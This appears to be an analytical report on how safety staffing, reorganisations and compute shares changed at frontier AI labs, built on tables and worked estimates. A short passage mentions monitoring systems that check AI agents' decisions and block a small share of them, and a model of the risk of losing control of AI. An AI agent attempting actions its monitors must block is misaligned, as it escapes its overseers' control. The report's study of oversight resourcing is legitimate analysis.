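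David Robinson's resignation became public at about the same time. He had led the writing of the safety reports that accompanied OpenAI's major launches, and argued in The Atlantic that the company's "culture is broken". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relayed TechCrunch's reporting, the essay criticised OpenAI's habit of releasing systems, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He thought that this approach guaranteed periodic failures, and that the failures were growing as systems became more capable. OpenAI replied that it continued to improve its safety measures.

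TechCrunch reported no connection between the resignation and the three dismissals. Robinson objected to a method of releasing products, while OpenAI accused the three researchers of mishandling information. Neither stated reason was a cut to the safety budget. It is unknown whether Robinson's post has been refilled.

Robinson also wrote that three and a half years at OpenAI made him one of its longest-serving employees. That is plausible, since the company had only about 400 people when he joined. It also means that very few of the remaining staff remembered how the earlier safety teams worked.

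### Does repeated dissolution mean shrinking investment?

OpenAI closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams within two years, and their leaders all eventually left. This suggests that investment in safety was shrinking, since a company that wanted to expand this work would be unlikely to keep breaking up the teams that did it, losing experienced people and interrupting projects each time. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* found that those who left often cited a lack of investment in safety.

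Lawfare argued that people who sincerely believed AI to be extremely dangerous would not have left OpenAI in 2024, giving up perhaps their best chance to reduce the danger, unless the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety work. It also considered other explanations: the researchers might not have believed their own warnings, OpenAI might have solved the problem, or the company might have learned that its systems would never become capable enough to pose a global threat.

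A more ordinary possibility is that a researcher thinks another employer is a better place to do the same work, as Schulman's move to Anthropic suggests. OpenAI's commitment could be weaker than a competitor's without having collapsed. The departures are therefore good evidence that some well-informed people had lost confidence in OpenAI, but little evidence of how much it was spending.

The main reply, which has real support, is that OpenAI moved the work into other teams. Some former Superalignment staff continued similar projects, all of Mission Alignment's staff were given new jobs, and preparedness work continued under several leaders. Kolter's total of about 200 people in 2026 also suggests that OpenAI had not stopped investing in safety altogether.

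But the reply covers only people who moved, not the 14 who, by Kokotajlo's estimate, had left. It also holds only if those who moved kept doing safety work. They may not have, since most of the interpretability researchers who stayed at OpenAI after Anthropic's founders left in 2021 went on to do something else. The 200 people in Kolter's count also included those working on model policy and investigations, so growth in those areas could have hidden a decline in long-term research.

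OpenAI had about 4,500 staff in March 2026. Even if all 30 people in Kokotajlo's group had kept their jobs through the reorganisations until then, their share of the company would have fallen from 3.9% to 0.7%.

The evidence that OpenAI lost safety staff, narrowly defined, in 2024 is fairly strong. The evidence on the 2026 changes suggests that OpenAI lost several experienced leaders through a reorganisation that also changed who could influence a launch, but it does not establish that overall safety staff fell. The number of teams closed adds little to either judgement, because a closure that moves seven people counts the same as one that follows the loss of a dozen researchers.

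Personnel records could settle most of the disagreement. The most useful records would list each closed team's members, their main jobs before the closure and a year later, and everyone hired to do the same work. Suppose a team of 20 closes, six people leave the company and 14 move to other teams. A year later, nine of those 14 still mainly do the old work, and the company has hired five more people for it. The number of people doing the work has fallen from 20 to 14, a cut of 30%, even though the company could truthfully say that most of the team had stayed. If the company's total staff doubled over the same year, the share doing this work would have fallen by 65%.

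Records of compute and spending would show whether the people who moved still had the resources to run experiments. To judge the authority of safety leaders, we would need to know how often they asked to change or delay a launch, and how often those requests were granted, before and after July 2026. If requests were granted as often under Glaese as under Heidecke, and safety leaders also changed more models during training, Chen's case for integration would be much stronger. If delays became rare while release cycles kept shortening, the critics' explanation would be the better one.

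## Safety team cuts and reorganisations at other developers

Microsoft closed an AI ethics team, Meta split one up, Google moved about 90 people out of its main AI lab, and xAI lost several safety leaders. Only Microsoft's cut can be measured from published figures. Its ethics and society team went from roughly 30 people in 2020 to none in March 2023. Most of the teams in the table worked on fairness or on harms from ordinary products, not on severe risks from advanced AI, so their closure is weak evidence about the narrow safety share.

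| Team | Before | After | Work | What happened to the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, ethics and society | About 30 (2020) | About 7 (October 2022), then 0 (March 2023) | Product harms | Most moved, the last seven or so lost their jobs |
| Meta, Responsible AI | Unknown | 0 (November 2023) | Fairness and product harms | Some lost their jobs, the rest moved |
| Google, responsible AI research | About 100 (May 2021) | Unknown | Fairness and product harms | Several left, including two team leaders |
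| Google, Responsible Innovation | Unknown | A tenth of its former size (early 2024) | Product reviews | The other nine tenths moved |
| Google DeepMind, AI responsibility | About 90 | About 90, outside the lab (September 2026) | Product harms and severe risks | All moved |
| xAI, safety | Unknown | 2 or 3 (March 2026) | Product harms and severe risks | Several leaders left |
| Anthropic, safety | Unknown | Unknown (February 2026) | Product harms and severe risks | At least one resignation |

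### Microsoft

The ethics and society team helped Microsoft's designers apply the company's AI principles to real products. According to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, it included engineers, designers and philosophers, and in its last months it studied the risks of putting OpenAI's models into Microsoft's software. In one memo, the team warned that Bing Image Creator could copy a living artist's style almost perfectly if a user typed the artist's name. The team suggested blocking such names. Employees said Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking them, while the company said it had modified the tool in response to the memo. This work was useful, but it falls outside the narrow definition of safety.

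In October 2022 a reorganisation left the team with about seven people. John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told staff that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands "at a very high speed". He said the team was not going away but "evolving", with more of its work moving into product teams. On 6 March 2023 the remaining members learned at a video meeting that Microsoft was closing the team, during layoffs of 10,000 people across the company.

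The layoffs removed only about a quarter of the team's 2020 staff. The other 23 or so had already gone, most of them to other jobs at Microsoft. Platformer did not report what the transferred staff went on to do, so the company could have lost anywhere from 23% of the team's ethics work, if everyone who had already gone continued it inside product teams, to all of it, if none of them did.

Microsoft said it had spent six years adding people responsible for putting its AI principles into practice, in product teams and in its Office of Responsible AI. It kept that office, which writes the company's rules, along with teams that advise senior leaders and help build responsible AI tools for its cloud service, according to *Microsoft eliminates its ethics and society unit*. The company gave no headcount for any of these groups. They would have needed to add only 30 people since 2020 to make up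 for the loss, which is plausible at a company of Microsoft's size. But the closed team had done a different job. A former member said colleagues often could not see how the office's principles applied to their products, and the team's job was to show them.

### Meta

Meta formed its Responsible AI team in 2019 to look for problems such as training data that was not diverse enough. In 2022 it closed a separate responsible innovation group, according to Startup Daily's *Not responsible*. It laid off some of the Responsible AI team in 2023, according to TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team*, and broke up the rest that November.

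Most of the remaining members of Meta's responsible AI team joined the group that builds the company's generative AI products, and the others went to AI infrastructure. According to Verdict's *Meta disbands responsible AI team*, a spokesperson said Meta would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI, and the former members were to keep supporting that work across the company. All three accounts relied on The Information, which broke the story, and none gives the team's size.

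The layoffs earlier in the year cut the team's staff, and the November breakup reorganised those who remained. Comparing the team's size in January with zero in December would wrongly attribute the job losses from the layoffs to the breakup. The breakup could still have weakened the work, because people who check a product for bias now shared managers with the people trying to release it.

Meta made one of two further cuts that came in a single week of October 2025. Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push* cited an Axios report that Meta was cutting around 600 jobs from Meta Superintelligence Labs, its AI division of nearly 3,000 employees. An internal memo gave excessive bureaucracy as the reason. Meta confirmed the layoffs, and SiliconANGLE's *Meta lays off 600 AI workers to streamline its Superintelligence Labs unit* (2025) listed research, product and infrastructure as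 the units affected. A newer unit, TBD Lab, lost nobody. Two years earlier, Meta had moved its Responsible AI staff to product and infrastructure units, so some of them may have been among the 600, but the reports don't identify the people who were laid off.

Meta also cut an unspecified number of jobs in its risk organisation. *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs* (Shibu, 2025) relayed a Business Insider report that Michel Protti, the company's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, had told staff that technology could now handle routine processes. These employees dealt with compliance across Meta's products, so few if any would count as safety staff in the narrow sense. Fewer reviewers could provide the same protection if the software works as well as Meta believes, but if it misses unusual cases, protection would fall by more than one would expect from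 the number of jobs cut.

Meta has not published the number of safety staff in its superintelligence group. The outside survey of September 2025 estimated that the whole company had five people in technical safety, which would be 0.17% of 3,000. The October layoffs would have raised that share to 0.21% without any new researchers if all five kept their jobs, and left it unchanged if one of them left. The survey's estimate is probably too low, but even a figure several times larger would leave Meta's share below 1%.

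### Google's ethics teams

The conflict at Google began in its Ethical AI group, which Margaret Mitchell started in 2017 and led with Timnit Gebru from 2018. Its researchers studied questions such as whether self-driving cars detect pedestrians of different skin colours equally well. In December 2020, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, Google told Gebru it had accepted her resignation. She said she had never offered it. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021 and later said she had taken confidential documents. Samy Bengio, a manager the team saw as an ally, resigned in April, according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*.

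The day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google announced that Marian Croak, a vice-president, would lead most of its work on responsible AI. Accounts differ on how many teams were merged under her. A Google representative told Tech Brew (2021) that there were 10. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) put the number at "dozens of research and technical teams", and the division's head of product later remembered five or six. By any of these counts, Croak's organisation was larger than Ethical AI before it had hired anyone.

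*Google Plans To Double AI Ethics Research Staff* (Mickle, 2021) reported Croak's announcement in May 2021 that her team would double to 200 researchers over the coming years, so it must have had about 100 at the time. A spokesman had told Bloomberg that spring that "hundreds" of people at Google worked on responsible AI. Both statements could be true if the higher figure included product, legal and policy staff. Anyone who took "hundreds" to mean 300 and compared it with a later count of 200 researchers would wrongly report a fall of a third when Google met its target.

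It is unknown whether Google ever doubled its AI ethics team as promised. Alex Hanna, a researcher who left in February 2022, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened", according to Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022). Croak replied that the teams were still growing, and Google declined to give numbers. Hanna's account is good evidence about the first nine months but not about later years, and Croak had set no deadline.

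More staff might not have given the division more influence. Blake Lemoine, an engineer there, said that other parts of Google did not have to ask the division for ethics reviews. If his colleagues could not persuade a product team that ethics would improve the product, the team went ahead without them.

A separate group, Responsible Innovation, did review products. Jen Gennai founded it in 2018 to check that Google's products followed the company's AI principles, including those on fairness and privacy, according to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*. Gennai left in January 2024, as did Sara Tangdall, another influential member. Chen (2024), in *Google splits up a key AI ethics watchdog*, reported that Google moved 90% of the team to trust and safety and left 10% in place. Trust and safety was part of the global affairs division, according to Digital Watch's *Google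 restructures its responsible AI innovation team*. Neither account mentions layoffs, so this looks like a reorganisation in which two senior people also left.

### Safety work inside Google DeepMind

Google was meanwhile moving other safety work into its main AI lab. In February 2024 Google DeepMind announced AI Safety and Alignment, an organisation that combined existing teams with new recruits. It would work on misinformation, bias and the safety of future, more general systems, according to WinBuzzer's *Google DeepMind Unveils New AI Safety and Alignment Organization* (2024). That April Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told employees that the Responsible AI teams in Google Research would also join the lab, "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently moved to trust and safety, and Pichai promised in *Building for our AI future*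 to invest more in testing there.

These transfers added safety staff to Google DeepMind but not to Google as a whole. Suppose a lab had 2,500 staff, 40 of whom worked on severe risks, and 100 people who worked on other safety or responsibility issues transferred in. The number of staff with safety or responsibility in their job descriptions would rise from 40 to 140, and their share from 1.6% to 5.4%, but the number working on severe risks would still be 40.

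In September 2026 Google moved some of this work out again, to its global affairs team, which also handles lobbying. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the safety group at roughly 90 people. The group had tested models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks and studied how chatbots affect their users, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relayed Wall Street Journal reporting.

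Some members feared losing their independence and their access to Gemini's developers, which they needed to ask the right questions. A few asked to join research teams that were staying in the lab, and Google refused. The company said the change would bring its responsibility teams closer together and strengthen their influence on models and products. But in 2024 Pichai had moved similar teams into the lab so that they would be near the models, and that reasoning counts against the company's claim.

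The transfer was part of a wider change. Demis Hassabis had stepped down from running Google DeepMind in August, though Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* describes him as continuing to advise the lab's leaders. Three engineers told Fortune that the rest of Google was partly absorbing the lab (*How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling*, 2026). Moving the responsibility team therefore does not necessarily reflect a particular view of safety, although it could affect the team's independence as much as if it did.

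None of the 90 appears to have lost a job, but the move could sharply reduce Google DeepMind's safety share. If the lab had 3,000 staff, 150 of whom worked on safety or responsibility, moving these 90 out would cut the share from 5% to 2.1%, while Google as a whole would still have all 150. The effect on the narrow share depends on how many of the 90 tested for weapons risks and how many studied chatbot users, and that split isn't public.

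Google DeepMind has continued this kind of work. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* that in October the lab was recruiting nuclear experts to help prevent dangerous misuse of its models. The recruits might add to the lab's capacity or replace what it had just sent to global affairs. The lab has also lost individual researchers for reasons other than safety staffing. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner described an unsuccessful campaign inside the company against its AI deal with the Pentagon, a dispute over how Google's AI will be used.

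### xAI

Jimmy Ba, a co-founder of xAI who led both research and safety there, announced his departure on 10 February 2026. *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tony Wu, another co-founder, had left the day before, and that at least six other researchers had left in the preceding weeks. Norman Mu also left, and said in a farewell post that he had led the safety team through its first risk management framework and model cards, which describe a model's abilities and limits.

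Former employees gave The Verge a bleak account of what remained. According to Futurism's *Safety Last*, one called safety a "dead org" and said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Many outlets repeated the phrase, but they were all quoting the same anonymous former employee. Devin Kim, an engineer, alleges in court that xAI dismissed him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present safety concerns to its leaders, according to Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). If he is right, the problems began at least five months before the February departures.

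Musk described the changes as a reorganisation that had required "parting ways with some people". He answered the criticism by saying that safety is everyone's job, according to MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026). In effect, he was claiming that embedded safety work had replaced the safety team. This is possible, and a headcount would not include such work. But work spread across a whole company is easy to drop when a deadline approaches, and Musk gave no figures on how much of it there was.

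Mentat's figure of two or three safety staff dates from March 2026, so it probably describes the team after these departures. Without an earlier count, the drop in staff cannot be calculated. That same month, Musk announced that he was rebuilding xAI "from the foundations up" as another co-founder left, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). SpaceX had absorbed xAI in February, so safety's share of resources after that should be based on the AI division alone.

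### Anthropic

Safety researchers also resigned publicly from Anthropic and OpenAI in February 2026 (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). The best-known case at Anthropic was Mrinank Sharma, who warned that AI was developing faster than people could control it. Dylan Scandinaro left Anthropic that month to run OpenAI's Preparedness team, which would be a second loss to Anthropic's safety staff if safety was his main job there.

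No report describes Anthropic closing a team or changing who manages its safety work. The company published no team sizes for the months before and after that February, so it is unknown whether its safety staff grew or shrank. One resignation would be 2.5% of the 40 narrow safety staff in the 2025 survey, and two would be 5%.

Hiring elsewhere in the company probably affected safety's share of staff more. If Anthropic grew steadily between the dates in its prospectus, it was adding about 245 people a month by then. To keep narrow safety staff at 2.1% of the company, it would have had to add about five safety researchers that month and replace any who left.

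### Adding ethics teams to advanced-AI safety teams

News coverage often uses "AI safety" for all of these groups. DIGITIMES, for example, called the 90 people at Google an "AI safety team" in its headline and an AI responsibility team in its text. Google DeepMind estimated that its severe-risk team had only 30 to 50 people in 2024, so the two figures refer to different groups.

Counting severe-risk and ethics teams together can hide growth in severe-risk staffing. Google DeepMind's severe-risk team grew by about 90% between the start of 2023 and August 2024. If it ended that period with 40 people, the middle of its range, it started with about 21. An industry total that also included Microsoft's ethics and society team, measured from its 2020 peak, would fall.

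Combining headcounts from different teams can also hide a cut. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that OpenAI's AGI safety group shrank from 30 people to 16 in 2024. If Google had doubled its number of ethics researchers as planned, a combined count of the two groups would have shown strong growth.

| Teams added together | Ethics staff | Severe-risk staff | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's ethics and society team, Google DeepMind's severe-risk team | 30 → 0 | 21 → 40 (+90%) | 51 → 40 (−22%) |
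| Google's ethics researchers (if the plan had succeeded), OpenAI's group | 100 → 200 | 30 → 16 (−47%) | 130 → 216 (+66%) |

The dates in each row also do not match exactly, which can mislead. If the first row used the seven people left on Microsoft's team at the start of 2023 instead of the 30 it had in 2020, the combined figure would rise by 43%, from 28 to 40.

Fairness staff and severe-risk staff need separate rows because a gain in one group does not make up for a loss in the other. A fairness specialist can't readily take over a test for biological weapons, and a weapons specialist can't readily take over fairness work. Teams that did both, like the one Google moved in 2026, need a third row, since nobody outside the company can yet tell how many of its members did each kind of work. A combined count is still reasonable for measuring how many people a company employs to prevent harm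 of any kind. A biased hiring tool hurts people now, and the paper that led to Gebru's exit was about large language models, the same technology that concerns researchers on severe risks.

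## Safety's share of computing power and money

Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6% of its research compute in one week of July 2026. This appears to be the only figure a frontier lab has given for safety's share of compute or budget in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI made the best-known pledge in July 2023, when it promised 20% of the compute it had secured by then for safety work. Fortune reported in 2024 that the team meant to use it never received close to that amount.

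### Why a share of staff can differ from a share of spending

Compute costs a frontier lab far more than staff do. Epoch AI quotes a press report that put OpenAI's projected expenses for 2022 at $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for everything else. Computing and data therefore made up about 76% of the projected total, and staff 16%.

Jacob Hilton estimated that OpenAI had about 30 alignment researchers that year, roughly 10% of its staff. At average pay, they would have cost about $9 million, or 1.6% of the company's expenses. Their full cost also depends on how much compute they used, which is not public, so the table shows that cost under three assumptions.

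| Assumed share of computing and data | Compute per researcher | Pay and compute together | Share of all expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.14 million | $13 million | 2.4% |
| 10% | $1.4 million | $51 million | 9.3% |
| 20% | $2.8 million | $92 million | 16.9% |

The same 30 people could have accounted for anything from a fortieth to a sixth of OpenAI's spending.

Some safety research, such as studying how people judge a model's answers, needs few chips, while training a large model several times to compare safety methods needs many. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic said that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety's share of compute does not directly represent the total effort.

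That point is fair, but it also benefits labs that report a low figure. A safety team with 2% of the chips may have all it can use, or it may be waiting for chips that managers gave to other teams. A record of refused requests would help distinguish the two cases.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and pledged 20% of the compute it had "secured to date", over four years, to aligning AI systems much more capable than people. The pledge covered only compute secured by that date, so any chips OpenAI acquired later would increase its total compute without increasing the pledge.

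Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute in the first year and its total then grew threefold every year. The pledge would be worth 20 units. If safety researchers had those 20 units throughout, their share in year *n* would be:

20% ÷ 3^(*n* − 1)

The pledge could also mean that they would use up 20 units in total, perhaps five in each of the four years. The two readings give very different results:

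| | Total compute | Share if safety has 20 units every year | Share if safety has 5 units every year | Units needed to keep a 20% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 20% | 5% | 20 |
| Year 2 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% | 60 |
| Year 3 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% | 180 |
| Year 4 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 540 |
| All four years | 4,000 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 800 |

OpenAI could have kept its promise and still given safety only 2% of its compute over the four years, or 0.5% on the narrower reading of the promise. To keep safety's share at 20%, it would have had to give safety 27 times as much compute in the fourth year as in the first.

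The growth rate in this example is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute has been tripling each year. The number of units is invented, because OpenAI did not say how much compute it had secured. "Secured" may have included chips it had ordered but not yet received, which would make the pledge larger than 20% of the chips then in use.

A fixed amount could still be a large offer for a new research team. In 2022, 20% of OpenAI's computing and data budget would have been about $83 million, nearly as much as the company expected to spend on all its staff. Many readers took the pledge as a promise that a fifth of OpenAI's compute would go to safety, but its wording guaranteed this for the first year at most.

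### What the team received

In May 2024, just after OpenAI dissolved the team, Fortune published an investigation based on accounts from about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, even though its total allocation never came close to 20%. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, had written publicly when he resigned that it was sometimes "struggling for compute". Sam Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do, but he did not address the 20%.

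Fortune's sources were anonymous, but there were several, and their account fits what Leike said under his own name. OpenAI could have argued that the pledge had more than three years left. On the narrower reading, the team was due only about four of its 20 units in the ten months it existed, and OpenAI might have planned to provide most of the compute later.

The refused requests weaken that defence, because a company saving compute for later would have less reason to turn down a team that was already short of it. The refusals also make it hard to explain the low figure by safety research needing few chips, since this team was asking for more.

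There is good evidence that the team received less compute than OpenAI pledged, but no public figure shows how much it received. The 20% pledge should not be used in any series as safety's actual share of OpenAI's compute in 2023.

### How fast the total grew

If Anthropic's safety budget had stayed fixed, its share of the company's spending would have fallen quickly. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Gan gives spending figures for two quarters in between, taken from Anthropic's prospectus.

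| Period | Spending | Annual rate | Multiple of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $433 million | $0.43 billion | 1 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $1.39 billion | $5.6 billion | 13 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $5.56 billion | $22 billion | 51 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Nearly $40 billion | About 92 |

If Anthropic had spent 10% of its 2023 total on compute for safety, it would have spent $43 million. At the latest rate, $43 million would be about 0.1% of the total, and 10% would be almost $4 billion a year.

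Compute spending also grew faster than staff. At the latest rate, it comes to about $7.5 million a year for each of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, compared with about $1.4 million for each of the 300 it had in late 2023. If Anthropic hired safety researchers in proportion to total staff, it would also have to increase each researcher's access to compute about fivefold to keep safety's share of spending constant.

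Spending is an imperfect measure of how much compute a lab has. Compute can grow faster than spending as chips become more powerful for their price, and more slowly than spending when a shortage raises prices. Spending rose by about 80% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and Anthropic mainly blamed expensive short-term computing contracts for its operating loss in the third quarter, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Higher prices probably account for some of the rise.

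### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

The prospectus that Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 is the most detailed public account of any independent frontier lab's finances, but it is not a good source for safety's share. Gan quotes its description of the company's compute as "a single, fungible pool" that managers direct among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic plans and assesses that pool "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", so it may have no regular figure for safety compute to publish. Gan assumed the model's 5% safety share. The real figure cited beside it for comparison, about 6% of research compute, comes from a separate Anthropic post of September 2026.

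Anthropic's spending commitments for future years also do not show how much computing power will go to safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. According to Fortune, a further filing on 2 November, which added third-quarter results, disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic could use the contracted capacity to train a more capable model, answer customers' questions or test a safety method.

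A lack of money does not seem to limit safety work at Anthropic. Mowshowitz noted that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Chips are scarcer. The prospectus says that demand for compute has historically exceeded available capacity. At least in the short run, giving safety more compute would mean giving less to customers or other research.

### The 73% outside paying customers

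Gan calculated from the prospectus that at most 38% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving paying customers in 2025, and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. At least 73% went to other uses in those six months.

Safety research is somewhere in that 73%, together with capability research, model development, employees' own use of Claude and answers to people who use it free of charge. Two invented labs show how little the figure reveals about safety:

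| Use of compute | Lab A | Lab B |
|---|---|---|
| Paying customers | 27% | 27% |
| Capability research and model development | 60% | 45% |
| Free users and internal use | 11% | 16% |
| Safety research | 2% | 12% |

Labs A and B both use 73% of their compute for purposes other than serving paying customers, but Lab B's safety share is six times Lab A's. Safety's share therefore can't be inferred from the 73% figure. The rise from at least 62% in 2025 to at least 73% in 2026 also doesn't show whether safety's share grew, because it could have come entirely from capability research or from free users.

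Combining the 73% with Anthropic's 6% for safety research gives a rough upper estimate. If everything outside paying customers was research and development, safety's share of all compute would be:

6% × 73% = 4.4%

If research and development was only 50% of compute, safety's share would be 3%. These estimates combine one week of chip use with six months of spending, so they give only a rough range. At the third quarter's spending rate, 3% to 4.4% would be about $300 million to $440 million a quarter. The upper quarterly figure is slightly more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2023. Safety researchers could therefore have far more compute than the whole company had three years earlier, even with a small share of the total.

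Gan cites estimates by Epoch AI that OpenAI put about three quarters of its compute spending into research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had received a constant 6% of that research spending, safety's share of total compute spending would have fallen from 4.5% to 3%, because serving customers took up more of the budget.

### Who would give up compute for safety

Gan mainly asks whether extra safety compute should come from customers or from capability research. In the model, a regulator wants to lower the risk that people lose control of AI while limiting both the services customers lose and the delay to new capabilities. Taking chips from customers leaves the pace of development unchanged, while taking them from capability research slows it. Slower development gives safety researchers more time but makes customers wait longer for better models.

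Whether it is better to take compute from research depends partly on how much research already has. Losing one percentage point delays research less when its share is large. Gan calculates that taking compute from research is the better choice once its share exceeds about 64%. Anthropic's figure is 73%, but that includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64%.

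The model also gives a rough estimate of how much a larger safety share might speed up learning about safety. Gan assumes that half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, for example because it comes from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% would speed up learning by about a fifth, and raising it to 20% would speed it up by half. Under these assumptions, OpenAI's pledge would have made a real difference if it had been a lasting share, but it would have sped up learning by much less than a factor of four.

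In Gan's main scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 58% when customers give up enough compute to raise safety's share from 5% to 14.8%. If the regulator schedules more of the safety work early, it falls to about 51% with the same loss to customers. Early work helps more because its findings protect against everything that follows, and customers lose less by giving up compute while models are weaker. The starting risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the returns to compute are also assumptions, so the results are not predictions. But they give a reason to look at when a lab uses its safety compute as well as how much. A pledge that leaves most of the compute until the fourth year would be worth less than one that provides it at the start.

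### Shares stated or promised in 2025 and 2026

The 6% that Anthropic published covers only one week, 13 to 20 July 2026, so a large safety experiment could have raised the share and a big training run could have lowered it. According to Gan, the figure relies on best-effort labels, which means that someone had to decide which jobs running on the chips counted as safety. Anthropic has given no earlier figure, so the 6% cannot show whether safety's share was growing.

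The figure may leave out some protective work. IT之家 reported that Anthropic's monitoring systems checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents in August 2026 and blocked about 0.002% of them. Other systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reach a human reviewer. If Anthropic counts the compute for this monitoring as a running cost rather than research, safety's share of total compute could be higher than the estimates above.

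Anthropic did not promise to keep the share at 6% or to raise it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* lists reserving compute for safety among the ways the company discussed to manage the pace of development. Anthropic expects its figures to change if labs coordinate a slowdown. It also plans to have independent evaluators monitor measures like this one, which would make later figures more reliable than the first.

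Governments have not set a minimum share either. Gan notes that in September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors and a board committee check the controls. The accord does not require companies to set aside compute for safety research, so a company could comply with it while safety's share fell.

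The disclosure scheme by Dean and Larsen would make a regular series of figures possible. Each lab would log the chip-hours of every job, convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work, and estimate how much capacity stood idle. It might publish the totals every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had classified as not improving capabilities. An outside auditor would then check the figures.

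Dean and Larsen's scheme may be better at detecting a large shift than at measuring a small safety share. They think that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if a lab tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could be larger than the 4% that goes to research without capability benefits in their example. An auditor could then confirm that capabilities work had fallen from 64% to 20%, but not that safety research had risen from 4% to 6%.

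### Time as a resource

A lab can also give safety more time. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that smaller-scale research would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its filters against misuse.

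The delay went further than Mowshowitz had expected after reading the prospectus closely. In October he concluded that Anthropic would bring in outside evaluators even if other labs did not, but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

Delaying a new model's training changes the order of a lab's work more than the amount. If 100 people work on safety at the lab, a six-week delay gives them 600 more person-weeks before training begins, while they can still change how the lab builds the model. But they would have worked those weeks anyway, so safety's share of staff stays the same.

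Safety's share of compute might rise, depending on what happens to the idle chips. Suppose pretraining would have used 20% of the lab's compute and safety research normally has 4%. If all the idle chips went to safety for the six weeks, its share would be 24% then and would average 6.3% over the year. If they went to customers or smaller capability experiments, safety's share would stay at 4%. Amodei announced a date for the training run but no new allocation of chips.

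The benefit also depends on how long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities. In Gan's main scenario, each month of safety research at a 5% share lowers all later danger by about 8%, so a six-week postponement would lower it by about 11%. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. On Gan's assumptions, that would lower later danger by less than 1%. The smaller figure is more plausible because Anthropic's other research continues and the delay does not bind its competitors.

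Slowing development would add risk if safety researchers learned nothing in the extra time. Gan separates the danger of training a more capable model from the danger of keeping an existing one in use. A delay prolongs the second danger because the lab relies on its current models for longer.

Amodei also announced that, as an experiment, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If safety researchers can use the model during the wait, they could test it before their colleagues rely on it and use it to speed up their own work. At a lab that finished four such models a year, they would have a better tool than capabilities researchers for 56 days, about 15% of the year.

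The 14-day wait adds no people or chips, and its value depends on how much better each new model is than the last. It also requires Anthropic to decide what counts as capabilities research. Under Dean and Larsen's strict rule, an engineer working on human feedback would have to wait 14 days, but under a looser rule that work could start on the first day.

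## Calculating the change and testing it

OpenAI's narrow safety staff made up between 3.4% and 10% of the company in August 2022 and about 1% or less in September 2025. This drop is the only clear change over several years at the three labs with usable counts. Google DeepMind's share may have risen or fallen, and Anthropic has only one narrow count, so its change can't be calculated.

| Lab | Date | Safety staff | Base (total staff) | Share | Same definition as the row above? |
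|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2016 to early 2017 | At least 2 | 52 | At least 3.8% | – |
| OpenAI | August 2022 | 10–30 | About 290 | 3.4–10% | No, all alignment researchers |
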